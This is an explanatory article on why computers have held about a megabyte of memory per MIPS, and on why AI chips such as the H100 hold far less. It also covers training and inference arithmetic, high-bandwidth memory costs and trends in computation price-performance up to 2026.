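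The industry expected this to continue. Bailey's *Challenges of Future High-End Computing* reproduced the industry's 1997 projections for 1999 to 2009. The capacity of a memory chip was to rise 64-fold, from 256 to 16,384 megabits. Processors were to have 25 times as many transistors and run at about twice the clock rate. If designers could turn all of that into speed, multiplying the two increases would make a processor about 52 times as fast, nearly keeping pace with memory. But finer printing accounts for only a factor of about 6.6 in either case. The rest had to come from larger chips and better circuit designs, which would not necessarily improve memory and processors equally.

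The shared process did much less for the speed of memory. *About Memory Bandwidth* (Shalf, 2007) reports that processor performance grew by 60% a year between 1980 and 2000, while DRAM performance grew by only 7%. Over twenty years, that compounds to a 12,000-fold gain for processors and a fourfold gain for DRAM. The capacity of DRAM chips, however, also grew by roughly 60% a year, so it kept pace with processor speed.

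This explanation applies only to computers built after semiconductor memory became common in the 1970s. The UNIVAC I stored data as sound waves in tubes of mercury, and the IBM 7090 stored it in tiny magnetic rings threaded on wires. Neither technology had much in common with the processor's circuits, so the similarity between the ratios of the 1960s and the 1980s has some other explanation or was partly luck.

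### Do bigger problems need proportionally more memory?

All the explanations so far assume that a faster computer can make good use of proportionally more memory, which isn't true for many scientific problems. A weather model, for example, divides space into a three-dimensional grid. A grid with n points along each side has n³ points, so the memory required grows as n³. The program has to go through the whole grid many times, and with many common methods the number of passes grows in proportion to n, so the work grows as n⁴. Doubling the resolution therefore takes eight times the memory but sixteen times the work.

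If scientists will wait equally long for each run, S must grow as n⁴. Then n grows as S^(1/4), and memory, which grows as n³, need only grow as S^(3/4). Bailey calls this the "3/4 rule". The same reasoning gives different results for other kinds of work. The last column of the table shows how much more memory a machine needs if it becomes 1,000 times as fast and its users fill the same running time with larger problems or more of them.

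| Work | Memory grows as | Operations grow as | Extra memory for 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More jobs of the same size (n jobs) | n | n | 1,000-fold |
| Sorting, starting from a million records | n | n log n | about 680-fold |
| 3-D simulation, fixed number of passes | n³ | n³ | 1,000-fold |
| 3-D simulation, passes grow as n | n³ | n⁴ | 178-fold |
| 3-D simulation, passes grow as n² | n³ | n⁵ | 63-fold |
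| Multiplying two n × n matrices | n² | n³ | 100-fold |

The business programs behind Amdahl's rule were mostly sorts, which need memory nearly in proportion to processing speed. The same is true of a shared computer that uses extra speed to serve more users with jobs of the same size. Physicists who use a faster machine to run one simulation in finer detail need much less memory for the same speed.

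Bailey applied the rule to a future one-petaFLOP/s computer and got about 30 terabytes of memory, instead of the 1,000 terabytes that one byte per FLOP/s would require. His figure follows if the starting point is a machine with one gigabyte and one gigaFLOP/s, because a millionfold increase in speed then requires about 32,000 times the memory. If the starting point is one terabyte and one teraFLOP/s, which was closer to the largest machines of his day, the rule gives 178 terabytes, about six times his figure.

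The rule describes later supercomputers fairly well. It predicts 5.6 times as much memory for every tenfold increase in speed, and the actual figure between ASCI Red and Fugaku works out to 4.9. But Red Storm, which came between them, had about twice as much memory as the rule predicts when scaling up from ASCI Red. Since designers also had to consider price and power, the agreement with Fugaku is only weak evidence that algorithms determined how much memory it had.

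Bailey doubted that the rule would last. Multigrid methods, which solve a coarse version of the problem first and then refine it, can keep the number of passes from growing with the grid. If they worked on a wide range of problems, a petaFLOP/s machine might need as much as 1,000 terabytes. He also expected such machines to spend the daytime on many smaller jobs, which would require the traditional ratio. According to the lecture slide *How Much Main Memory?*, some data-intensive applications need one byte per FLOP/s or more. However, when a simulation follows change over time, a finer grid usually requires shorter time steps, so the number of passes can grow even with an excellent solver.

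Kung (1986), in *Memory Requirements for Balanced Computer Architectures*, considered the different problem of how much local memory a processor needs to avoid waiting for outside data. He called a processor balanced for a task if it spends equal time calculating and transferring data. If its speed rises by a factor α while its connection to the outside stays the same, then to stay balanced it has to do α times as many operations on each number it fetches, which takes more local memory.

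In matrix multiplication, a local memory of M words can hold a square block of the answer with √M rows and √M columns. To calculate the block, the processor fetches √M rows from one matrix and √M columns from the other. If each row and column has N entries, it fetches 2N√M words and performs about 2NM operations, or √M operations per word. Doubling the operations per word therefore takes four times the memory, and increasing them by a factor of α takes α² times. For a three-dimensional grid, the memory must grow by a factor of α³. Sorting needs even more, because the original memory size must be raised to the power α. A processor that was balanced with 1,000 words would need a million after its speed doubled. Multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers uses each matrix entry only once, so extra local memory cannot restore the balance.

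Kung's results imply that memory may have to grow faster than processor speed, whereas the 3/4 rule implies that it grows more slowly. The growth may have to be much faster if the outside connection is the one to the disk, because disks have improved slowly. Gray and Graefe estimated that disk access speeds had risen only tenfold in twenty years, which supports Gray and Shenoy's finding that data servers needed more memory per MIPS than before. But if the connection speeds up as much as the processor, α is one and, under Kung's analysis, no extra memory is needed.

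The analysis gives exact proportionality in one arrangement. Suppose p² processors form a p-by-p square, each has the same amount of memory, and only those on the edge exchange data with the outside. Speed and memory both grow as p², but the bandwidth of the edge grows only as p. Speed relative to bandwidth therefore rises by a factor of p, so matrix multiplication needs p² times the memory, which is exactly what the square has. This is a mathematical reason for a constant ratio, but it depends on the layout and the task. A three-dimensional grid calculation on the same square would need p³ times the memory.

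In *Balance principles for algorithm-architecture co-design*, Czechowski, Battaglino and colleagues later extended Kung's analysis to chips with many processing units. They started from a 2010 Nvidia GPU and assumed that its speed, bandwidth and fast on-chip memory would grow at the rates typical of ordinary processors over the previous thirty years. They projected that by about 2020 data transfer would limit even matrix multiplication, although the fast memory would be thirty times as large. Balance required that memory to grow faster than speed, but at the assumed rates it would grow more slowly.

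### A law or an accident of prices?

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict if speed suddenly became ten times cheaper relative to memory. If the ratio depended on human patience, it would hardly change in computers that people use directly. If buyers were balancing their spending and s was between a half and one, memory per MIPS would eventually fall by a factor of three to ten. The shared manufacturing process explains only why relative prices were slow to shift this way. Amdahl's two megabytes would hold until programmers wrote new programs.

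Human patience is the best candidate for a law linking memory to speed, because it doesn't depend on chip prices. But it applies only to machines that answer people by going through most of their memory, and much of the evidence for a constant ratio comes from machines that didn't work that way. The constant ratio looks more like an accident of prices, reinforced by sorting jobs and shared machines that did need memory in proportion to speed.

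Gray and Graefe's five-minute rule shows how long such an accident can last. Under the rule, a computer should keep data in memory, not just on disk, if programs use it at least every five minutes or so. Over about a decade, the price of memory fell 200-fold and the price of a disk drive tenfold, which should have made it worthwhile to keep data in memory even if programs used it much less often. But disks also became faster and computers fetched data in larger blocks, so the break-even time rose only from 170 to 266 seconds, although no mechanism kept it stable. Moravec's ratio was slightly less accidental, because buyers and manufacturers corrected machines that strayed too far from it, as Apple did after the four-megabyte Macintosh. The ratio they returned to still depended on what memory and speed cost at the time.

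## Why do AI chips hold so little memory for their speed?

Nvidia's H100, one of the most widely used AI chips of the mid-2020s, has 80 GB of memory and a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. (Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s, but according to a footnote, that speed requires matrices specially prepared so that the chip can skip half the numbers.) The H100's ratio of memory to speed is 0.00008 bytes per operation per second, about one twelve-thousandth of Moravec's. Neural networks can run on such a chip because they do far more arithmetic with each stored number than the sorting jobs and shared mainframes behind the old rule did. The amount of arithmetic per stored number depends on whether the chip is training a model or using it to write text.

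### Training uses each weight trillions of times

Engineers also call a model's parameters its weights. During training, the model reads text while a program adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more operations. A model with N weights that trains on D tokens therefore needs a training compute of about

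C = 6ND

which is also the approximation in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Developers can spend the same C on a large model that reads little text or a small one that reads a lot. To find the best division, Hoffmann, Rae and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. They concluded that the number of tokens should double whenever the number of weights doubles, and the usual rule of thumb became 20 tokens per weight. As a test, they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, using as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, with 280 billion. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

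With D = 20N, the formula becomes C = 120N², so

N = √(C/120)

The memory needed for the weights therefore grows only as the square root of compute. The table compares Chinchilla with a hypothetical model trained with 100 times the compute.

| | Chinchilla | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Weights | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
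| Memory for 16-bit weights | 140 GB | 1,400 GB |

If both models have to finish training in the same time, the larger one needs 100 times the speed but only 10 times the memory. A model that needs 1,000 times the speed would need about 32 times the memory, whereas Bailey's 3/4 rule for scientific simulations gives 178 times. The training text grows at the same rate as the weights, but it can stay on disk because training uses each passage only once or a few times.

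The square root describes how the required ratio falls as models grow, but the ratio is already low because training runs take so long. Each of Chinchilla's weights took part in 8.4 trillion operations during training, or about 1.6 million per second if the run lasted 60 days. *AI and Memory Wall* assumes that training takes at least six bytes of memory per weight, since the program has to store both the weight and information for adjusting it. That comes to about 0.000004 bytes per operation per second, a twentieth of what the H100 has. Real training runs use much of the spare memory for intermediate results and for extra copies of the weights on different chips.

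The rule of 20 tokens per weight is less firm than the formula for C. It comes from fitting an equation to the results of many training runs:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, and E is the part that no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. For a fixed C, the loss is lowest when αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ. If α and β are equal, this gives D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which is the same for every C. With the values in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), where both exponents are about 0.35 and B is 2.85 times A, this ratio is 20. If the exponents were unequal, memory would grow somewhat faster or slower than the square root of C.

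Developers have also departed from the rule on purpose. Before 2022 they mostly enlarged their models while keeping the amount of text about the same, which makes memory grow in direct proportion to compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion weights, although the rule gives only 51 billion for its training compute. For Meta's larger LLaMA 3 model of 2024, the rule gives about 230 billion weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that the model had 70 billion and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per weight. Meta used extra compute to train a smaller model, which costs less to run and takes about a third of the memory.

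Mixture-of-experts models push the ratio of memory to arithmetic back up. They divide many of their weights into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion per token, so it needs 3.6 times as much memory as an ordinary model that does the same arithmetic. A model designer would consider that a large increase, but it is small compared with the 12,000-fold gap.

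### Operations per byte and the roofline

Reusing each number many times also makes up for slow memory. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves between memory and processor. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, used it to set an upper limit on a program's speed:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

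On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises in a straight line until it reaches the peak speed and then stays flat, like a sloping roof that meets a level one. The corner is the ridge point, the lowest intensity at which a program can use the processor's full speed. The MacBook Air's GPU has a ridge point of about 21 operations per byte. Bandwidth limits any program with a lower intensity.

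A computer with a two-core AMD Opteron processor, tested by Williams and colleagues, had a ridge point of about 1 operation per byte. Its four-core successor had the same memory bandwidth but four times the arithmetic speed, so its ridge point was 4.4. The H100 peaks at 989 teraFLOP/s and can move 3.35 terabytes per second, which gives a ridge point of 295. Much of the increase comes from narrower numbers and matrix circuits. With 64-bit numbers, which the Opteron's rating used, the H100 peaks at 67 teraFLOP/s and its ridge point is 20.

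Multiplying two large matrices can reach 295 operations per byte. If each matrix has n rows and columns of 16-bit numbers, the multiplication takes about 2n³ operations. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, which moves 6n² bytes if it moves each number only once. The intensity is then n/3 operations per byte, which exceeds 295 when n is above 885. Multiplying two lists of numbers pair by pair and adding up the results takes only half an operation per byte, however long the lists are. JAX's *All About Rooflines* explains that such a low, constant intensity leaves most hardware waiting for data.

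Language models do both kinds of work, which is why Apple's M5 laptop gained so much more at reading prompts (prefill) than at writing answers (decode). Training resembles prefill, since the model processes many tokens at once and mostly multiplies large matrices. For each token in decode, the chip fetches each weight from memory, multiplies it by one number and adds the result to a total. For a 16-bit weight, that is two operations for two bytes, an intensity of 1.

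*AI and Memory Wall* compares the speed of BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once, and GPT-2, which writes one token at a time, on the same Intel processor. The two models are about the same size and needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it had to move far more data.

### One H100 with one user, and with many

Meta's smaller LLaMA 3 model has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 GB as 16-bit numbers. The H100 needs at least 4.8 milliseconds to read them for each token, so it can write at most about 209 tokens per second for one user. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.016 milliseconds at peak speed. By the roofline formula, an intensity of 1 limits the chip to 3.35 teraFLOP/s, which is a third of one percent of its peak and about the same as the peak speed of the MacBook Air's GPU.

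The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, in a batch. The chip uses each weight for every user before fetching the next, so with 16-bit weights the number of operations per byte equals the number of users. Arithmetic and data transfer take equal time at a batch of 295 users. Storing the weights and calculating in eight bits doubles both the operations per byte and the chip's peak speed, so the balance stays at 295. Storing the weights in four bits while still calculating in 16 quadruples the operations per byte and lowers the balance to about 74 users.

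But this calculation ignores each user's context. To avoid processing the whole conversation again for every new token, the model saves intermediate results for each earlier token in a key-value cache. In bytes, its size with 16-bit numbers is

2 × (layers) × (key-value heads) × (numbers per head) × (tokens) × 2

The first 2 is for the two lists the model saves, the keys and the values, and the last 2 is the number of bytes used to store each number. A layer is one stage of the model's processing, and a head is one of several parallel mechanisms for finding relevant earlier tokens. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache of the small LLaMA 3 needs 537 MB for a context of about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB for 128,000. At the longer length, the cache is larger than the model itself.

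After loading the weights, an H100 has 64 GB left, which is room for the caches of 119 users with 4,000 tokens each, so the batch can't reach 295. At each step of writing, the chip reads the weights once for all users, but it has to read a separate cache for each one. Reading the full 80 GB takes 24 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 2, so even with 119 users the chip spends more than 90% of the time waiting for data. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, it has room for only three users.

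In this example, more bandwidth would raise output far more than more speed or more memory. With 119 users, the chip generates about 5,000 tokens per second in total. Doubling its arithmetic speed would leave total output almost unchanged, while doubling its bandwidth would nearly double it. Doubling the memory would make room for 268 users, but each step would take twice as long, so total output would rise by only 13%.

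Extra memory is worth much more when the model barely fits. The 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA 3 takes up 140 GB. Two H100s have 160 GB, which leaves room for about 15 users with 4,000 tokens each. Three have 240 GB and can serve about 75. If the chips share the work evenly and lose no time communicating, a step takes 24 milliseconds in both cases, so adding a third chip gives five times the output. These figures are upper limits, since real chips don't reach their full bandwidth, but they show that the value of an extra gigabyte can range from almost nothing to a great deal, depending on the customer.

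### From one second to 24 milliseconds

The H100's time constant is 0.08 milliseconds by Moravec's definition, which ignores bandwidth. If we measure by bandwidth instead, it is 24 milliseconds, as in the example, which is about 40 times shorter than Moravec's one second.

An H100 with one byte of memory per FLOP/s would have 989 terabytes. At its present bandwidth, the chip would take about five minutes to read all of that memory once, so a program that must read all its data for every token could hardly use that much. The memory would also cost about $10 million at $10 per gigabyte, roughly the price that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated for one common type of memory in spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026).

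Large AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that sit right next to the processor and connect to it through a thousand or more data lines. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives rough figures for HBM and its alternatives. The last column, calculated from these figures, is the time to read the whole memory once.

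| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.03 seconds |
| LPDDR5 module (low-power DRAM) | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 0.3 seconds |
| DDR5 module (ordinary server DRAM) | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 1.3 seconds |
| High-bandwidth flash stack (in development) | 512 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.3 seconds |
| Flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 17 minutes |

Ordinary server memory is still close to Moravec's one second. The time needed to read a full stack of HBM has also been fairly stable. Ma and Patterson list six generations from 2013 to 2026, and the largest stack in each takes between 28 and 56 milliseconds to read (arithmetic). Capacity and bandwidth both grew 16-fold over the period. AI chips have lost the old proportion between memory and arithmetic speed, but the capacity and bandwidth of their memory have stayed roughly proportional.

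That proportion suits decode well. A chip that reads its whole memory every 24 milliseconds gives each user 42 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. If HBM stacks held ten times as much at the same bandwidth, a chip that filled them would give each user only about four tokens per second. Moravec's argument from human patience fits text generation better than it fitted word processors, because the chip reads most of its memory to generate each token. But there is no evidence that HBM's designers had reading speed in mind. Many recent models also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before the user sees an answer, and at 24 milliseconds per token, every 1,000 of them add 24 seconds to the wait.

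### The memory wall

William Wulf and Sally McKee introduced the phrase "memory wall" in 1995, with a simple calculation. Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in a small, fast cache and has to fetch the other 20%, or one piece in five, from DRAM. If a fetch takes longer than five processor cycles, the fetches determine how fast the program runs, and a faster processor doesn't speed it up. Wulf and McKee expected most programs to reach that point eventually because processors were improving much faster than DRAM.

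*AI and Memory Wall* (2024) followed the trend over the next two decades. Every two years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware tripled, while DRAM bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, that compounds to 60,000-fold for arithmetic, 100-fold for memory and 30-fold for connections. Ma and Patterson found a smaller gap for Nvidia's GPUs. Between 2012 and 2022, their speed with 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold and their bandwidth 17-fold, so the ridge point rose about fivefold, compared with 23-fold per decade at the rates in *AI and Memory Wall*. Narrower numbers probably explain much of the difference, since they raised the speed of AI chips but did not affect a comparison in 64 bits.

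Part of the reason is physical. Chipmakers can put more arithmetic circuits anywhere on a processor, but the connections to memory have to leave through its edges, and only a few HBM stacks fit alongside. Moving data also takes a lot of energy. Patel and Singh report that in an older type of chip, with features of about 45 nanometres, fetching 64 bits from DRAM took 1,300 to 2,600 trillionths of a joule, while an arithmetic operation took only a few.

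Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid DRAM altogether by building chips with large amounts of SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew the SRAM and that both companies had to add external DRAM. They recommend giving up some arithmetic speed for more memory bandwidth and capacity, for example by stacking memory and processors together. They think current AI chips suit training and prefill but not decode. When they wrote, in January 2026, no GPU or Google TPU had been designed only for running language models. Many companies already do prefill and decode on separate servers, so they could use different chips for each.

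### Most of the money already goes to memory

Although AI chips hold little memory for their speed, memory accounts for most of what their designers spend on components. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated this spending in May 2026 for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It used company accounts, suppliers' filings and analysts' reports to work out the cost of the parts in each chip, then multiplied that by the number of chips produced each quarter. The share spent on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The processors' share stayed at about 13% or 14%, and the rest went to smaller parts and packaging, which joins the processor and memory.

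These shares are estimates with wide margins. When Epoch varied only the cost of memory within its 90% range, the share was 48% to 56% in early 2024 and 60% to 67% in late 2025, so it still rose. In the most extreme case, with memory at one end of its range and all other costs at the opposite end, the ranges widen to 42% to 62% and 54% to 73%, which overlap, but all the costs are unlikely to be wrong in this way at once. Errors in the number of each chip produced could also affect the result. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

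The estimate helps explain why designers accept so much idle arithmetic capacity. By late 2025 they were spending almost five times as much on memory as on processors (arithmetic). Halving the processor's arithmetic circuits would save at most a few percent of component costs, but make the chip much slower at training and prefill. Spending the savings on memory would add little capacity. The low ratio of bytes to operations is therefore consistent with Moravec's idea that buyers spend the next dollar where it helps most.

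Memory's rising share of spending is less clear evidence that memory and speed are poor substitutes. Under the substitution formula, that share should rise when memory becomes more expensive relative to speed, provided that s is below one and the work stays the same. Ma and Patterson, using figures from Citi Research, put the increase in HBM's price per gigabyte at 35% between 2023 and 2025. If designers had bought the same parts at otherwise unchanged prices, that alone would have raised memory's share from 52% to 59% (arithmetic). But the parts changed. Nvidia's H100 had five HBM stacks, while the next generation had eight, and each stack could hold more. The work changed too, because companies were running more language models for customers. The rise in memory's share is consistent with poor substitution but could also have come from new designs and scarcity.

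Software gives better evidence. Speed is an excellent substitute for capacity during training, because a program can discard intermediate results and recalculate them when it needs them. *AI and Memory Wall* reports that this can reduce the memory required up to fivefold for only 20% more computation. Designers have also changed the models to need less memory. The 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA 2 needs a 2.1 GB cache for 4,000 tokens, but the 70-billion version needs only 1.3 GB, because groups of its heads share the same keys and values. Patel and Singh describe a more compact method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which shrinks the cache about tenfold compared with the original design. In decode, however, extra arithmetic speed cannot replace bandwidth, as the H100 example showed. Programmers can only rearrange the work so that it needs less data.

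### Ordinary memory for AI agents

Epoch's estimate leaves out the ordinary memory that the companies running AI models also buy for their servers. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2026 that memory of all kinds would take about 30% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending that year, up from 8% in 2023 and 2024. In August, the market research firm TrendForce forecast 47% for 2026 and 68% for 2027 (*Memory Prices Soar*, 2026). Its forecast explicitly includes flash storage and came after several more months of rising prices, so the two estimates are not directly comparable.

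Scarcity explains most of this increase. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown only about 4%. The average price must have risen about 4.5-fold. After such a rise, a company that had spent 8% of its budget on memory would spend 28% on it even if it bought the same equipment. Buyers evidently couldn't do without the memory in the short run, but the share is weak evidence of what they would choose once manufacturers can expand supply.

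But the kinds of memory they wanted changed. In late 2025, as spending shifted from training models to running them, cloud companies began to buy more general-purpose servers alongside AI servers. According to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), TrendForce saw demand spread from HBM and the largest server modules to ordinary modules of many sizes. By the second quarter of 2026, TrendForce attributed part of the demand for these modules to AI agents, the Russian technology site MegaObzor reported. Counterpoint expected agents and the growing number of general-purpose processors in AI servers to push DRAM prices even higher, according to the Chinese site TMTPost (2026).

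An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using other software, such as by searching a database, opening web pages, or writing and testing a program. The model runs on an AI chip, but the database, the browser and the test run on general-purpose processors, which need ordinary memory in roughly the old proportions. Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, described a similar shift in August. Lin (2026), in *Research Insight*, concluded from its earnings call that AI demand was spreading to a wider mix of memory products and that supply would stay tight through 2028. HBM and ordinary DRAM also compete for the same factories. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites a projection that data centres would use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026.

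Agents therefore raise the ratio of memory to speed in a data centre, but not enough to restore the old ratio. A server with eight H100s has a peak speed of 7.9 petaFLOP/s and 640 GB of HBM. Adding 10 terabytes of ordinary memory for the agents' other software would raise its ratio about 17-fold, to 0.0013 bytes per operation per second, which is still less than 1/700 of Moravec's.

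## How fast has computation become cheaper, and is it still?

Forecasts like Moravec's depend even more on the price of computation than on the ratio of memory to speed. If a dollar buys twice as much speed every year, a computer that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1 million in ten years. If the doubling takes four years, it will still cost $177 million. Researchers have measured rates close to both over the past century.

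### From calculators to GPUs

Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, plotted how many MIPS $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. The figure rose a thousandfold every 20 years between 1940 and 1980, and by the 1990s it was rising a thousandfold every ten years. Growth at a constant rate would make a straight line on his graph, which has a logarithmic scale, but the points curve upwards. Moravec saw this as accelerating innovation, and thought the pace would make humanlike robots possible before the middle of the 21st century.

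In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion over hand calculation, depending on the standard of comparison. He found a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. Even if all the improvement came after 1940, performance grew by no more than about 60% a year on average, well below the pace Moravec saw in the 1990s.

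That pace did not last. The research group AI Impacts, in *Trends in the cost of computing*, estimated that computing power per dollar grew tenfold about every four years over the quarter-century to the mid-2010s, but slowed to tenfold every 10 to 16 years in the last six to eight years of that period. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, found that GPUs improved faster than this later rate. GPU speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years across 470 models released between 2006 and 2021, and every 2.1 years for models that machine-learning researchers typically used.

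Those GPU figures use peak speed with 32-bit numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, which charts a similar measure, notes that modern AI training typically uses less precise, faster formats. A newer series from Epoch AI adjusts for how many bits each number uses, and shows performance per dollar growing 49% a year for AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025. In Epoch's comparison of two Nvidia chips, the GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much.

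The table converts all these results to the same form. They are all for buying hardware, not renting it.

| Period | What the rate measures | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1940 | Moravec: speed of calculators compared with hand methods | 19% | 4.0 years |
| 1940–1980 | Moravec: MIPS per $1,000 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 1990s | Moravec: MIPS per $1,000 | 100% | 1.0 year |
| After 1940 | Nordhaus: computer performance, upper limit | about 60% | about 1.5 years |
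| About 1990–2015 | AI Impacts: FLOP/s or MIPS per dollar | 78% | 1.2 years |
| About 2008–2015 | AI Impacts: 32-bit peak speed or benchmark score per dollar | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 years |
| 2006–2021 | Hobbhahn and Besiroglu: 32-bit peak speed per dollar, all GPUs | 33% | 2.5 years |
| 2006–2021 | Hobbhahn and Besiroglu: the same, GPUs used for machine learning | 40% | 2.1 years |
| 2016–2025 | Epoch AI: P100 to GB300, peak bit-operations per dollar | 49% | 1.7 years |
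| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI: average of AI chips sold, peak bit-operations per dollar | 49% | 1.7 years |

Small differences between the rows mean little, because the rows use different units and selections of machines, but this less easily explains the large differences. At Moravec's rate for the 1990s, a dollar buys a thousand times as much computation after ten years. At Epoch's rate it buys 54 times as much, and at the slowest rate AI Impacts found, only four times. Recent growth is close to the average for 1940 to 1980, and the 1990s look like an exceptional decade.

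### What the average dollar bought

Most price-performance studies count every chip equally, whether customers bought a million of them or a few hundred. Epoch's new series instead covers 24 AI chips and weights each by its sales:

performance per dollar = total performance of all chips sold in a quarter ÷ total spending on them

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its performance is about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. At its 2025 price of $26,000, that is about 610 billion bit-operations per second per dollar. The average for all chips rose from 560 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars.

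Epoch's estimate of 49% a year comes from fitting an exponential curve to the 12 quarters, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a lower rate, about 40% a year, because growth was uneven. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year up to mid-2024. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, then came to account for most of the spending, and performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year.

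The following table shows how the change happened. The shares of spending are calculated from Epoch's quarterly figures.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Share of spending, late 2024 | Share of spending, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.32 | 10% | 0% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 51% | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 20% | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 0% | 53% |
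| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 2% | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 2% | 3% |
| Others | 2.42 | 15% | 15% |

Hardly any of the improvement came from price cuts on existing chips, and nearly all the rest came from buyers moving to new ones. An H100 offered only 25% more computation per dollar at the end of 2025 than in early 2023, partly because inflation lowered its real price. Some of the gain had little to do with technology. The H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules, was poor value and lowered the average in 2024. Leaving it out reduces the growth between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025 from about 80% to 66% (arithmetic).

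By the end of 2025 the switch to Blackwell was nearly complete, and the average improved by only about 2% between the last two quarters. The average rises in steps as new generations of chips arrive, so a few flat quarters before the next one would not mean that progress had stopped. Two years of rapid growth that include one step are also weak evidence of the long-run rate. The P100 comparison is better evidence because it covers several generations, and it gives the same 49%.

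Epoch's measure also uses peak speeds, but the performance buyers get depends on software, networking and memory bandwidth, which matters most when a model generates text. And because the measure counts bits, it misses the gain when a model works just as well with narrower numbers. An H100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but its score stays the same.

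The prices are rough too. Nvidia's chips have no official list price, so Epoch estimates what customers paid at about the time each chip went on sale in volume. For all of them except the H100 and H200, it uses that same price in every later quarter. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and for these Epoch counts what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. That excludes the profit they make from renting the chips to others, which is a large part of why the TPU v6e looks two and a half times as cost-effective as the GB300.

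Finally, the prices are for the chip or its module, while most customers need a complete server. In 2026, Hashrate Index's *Announcement* gave a median asking price of $40,555 per GPU for a new Hopper server, the type that holds H100s. Epoch's price for the chip was $26,000. Servers with Blackwell Ultra chips were offered at $68,035 per GPU. Asking prices for one such eight-GPU server ranged from $399,999 to $682,000, so buyers in the same month could get very different price-performance.

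### Rents went up in 2026

Computation became more expensive for customers who rent their chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the chip's peak speed, a dollar bought 2.1 million trillion operations in October and 1.5 million trillion in March (arithmetic). Many companies could not rent chips at any price. Half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for a group of 64 H100s or H200s had none left.

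Until then, rents had been falling. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a typical range of $2.70 to $3.40 for one-year H100 contracts in the first half of 2023. The midpoint fell 44% by October 2025, then recovered about half of that loss by April 2026. The firm's broader index, which also includes posted prices, barely moved between October and March. Providers change their posted prices only occasionally, so such an index can fail to show the start of a shortage.

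The most widely quoted figures for the rest of the year come from Ornn, a company that publishes rental prices and helps match buyers with sellers. Sternstein's *Charts of the Week* (2026), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used Ornn's data in October. Asianet Newsable and the Russian-language article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) both reported on that post, but they give different increases since January.

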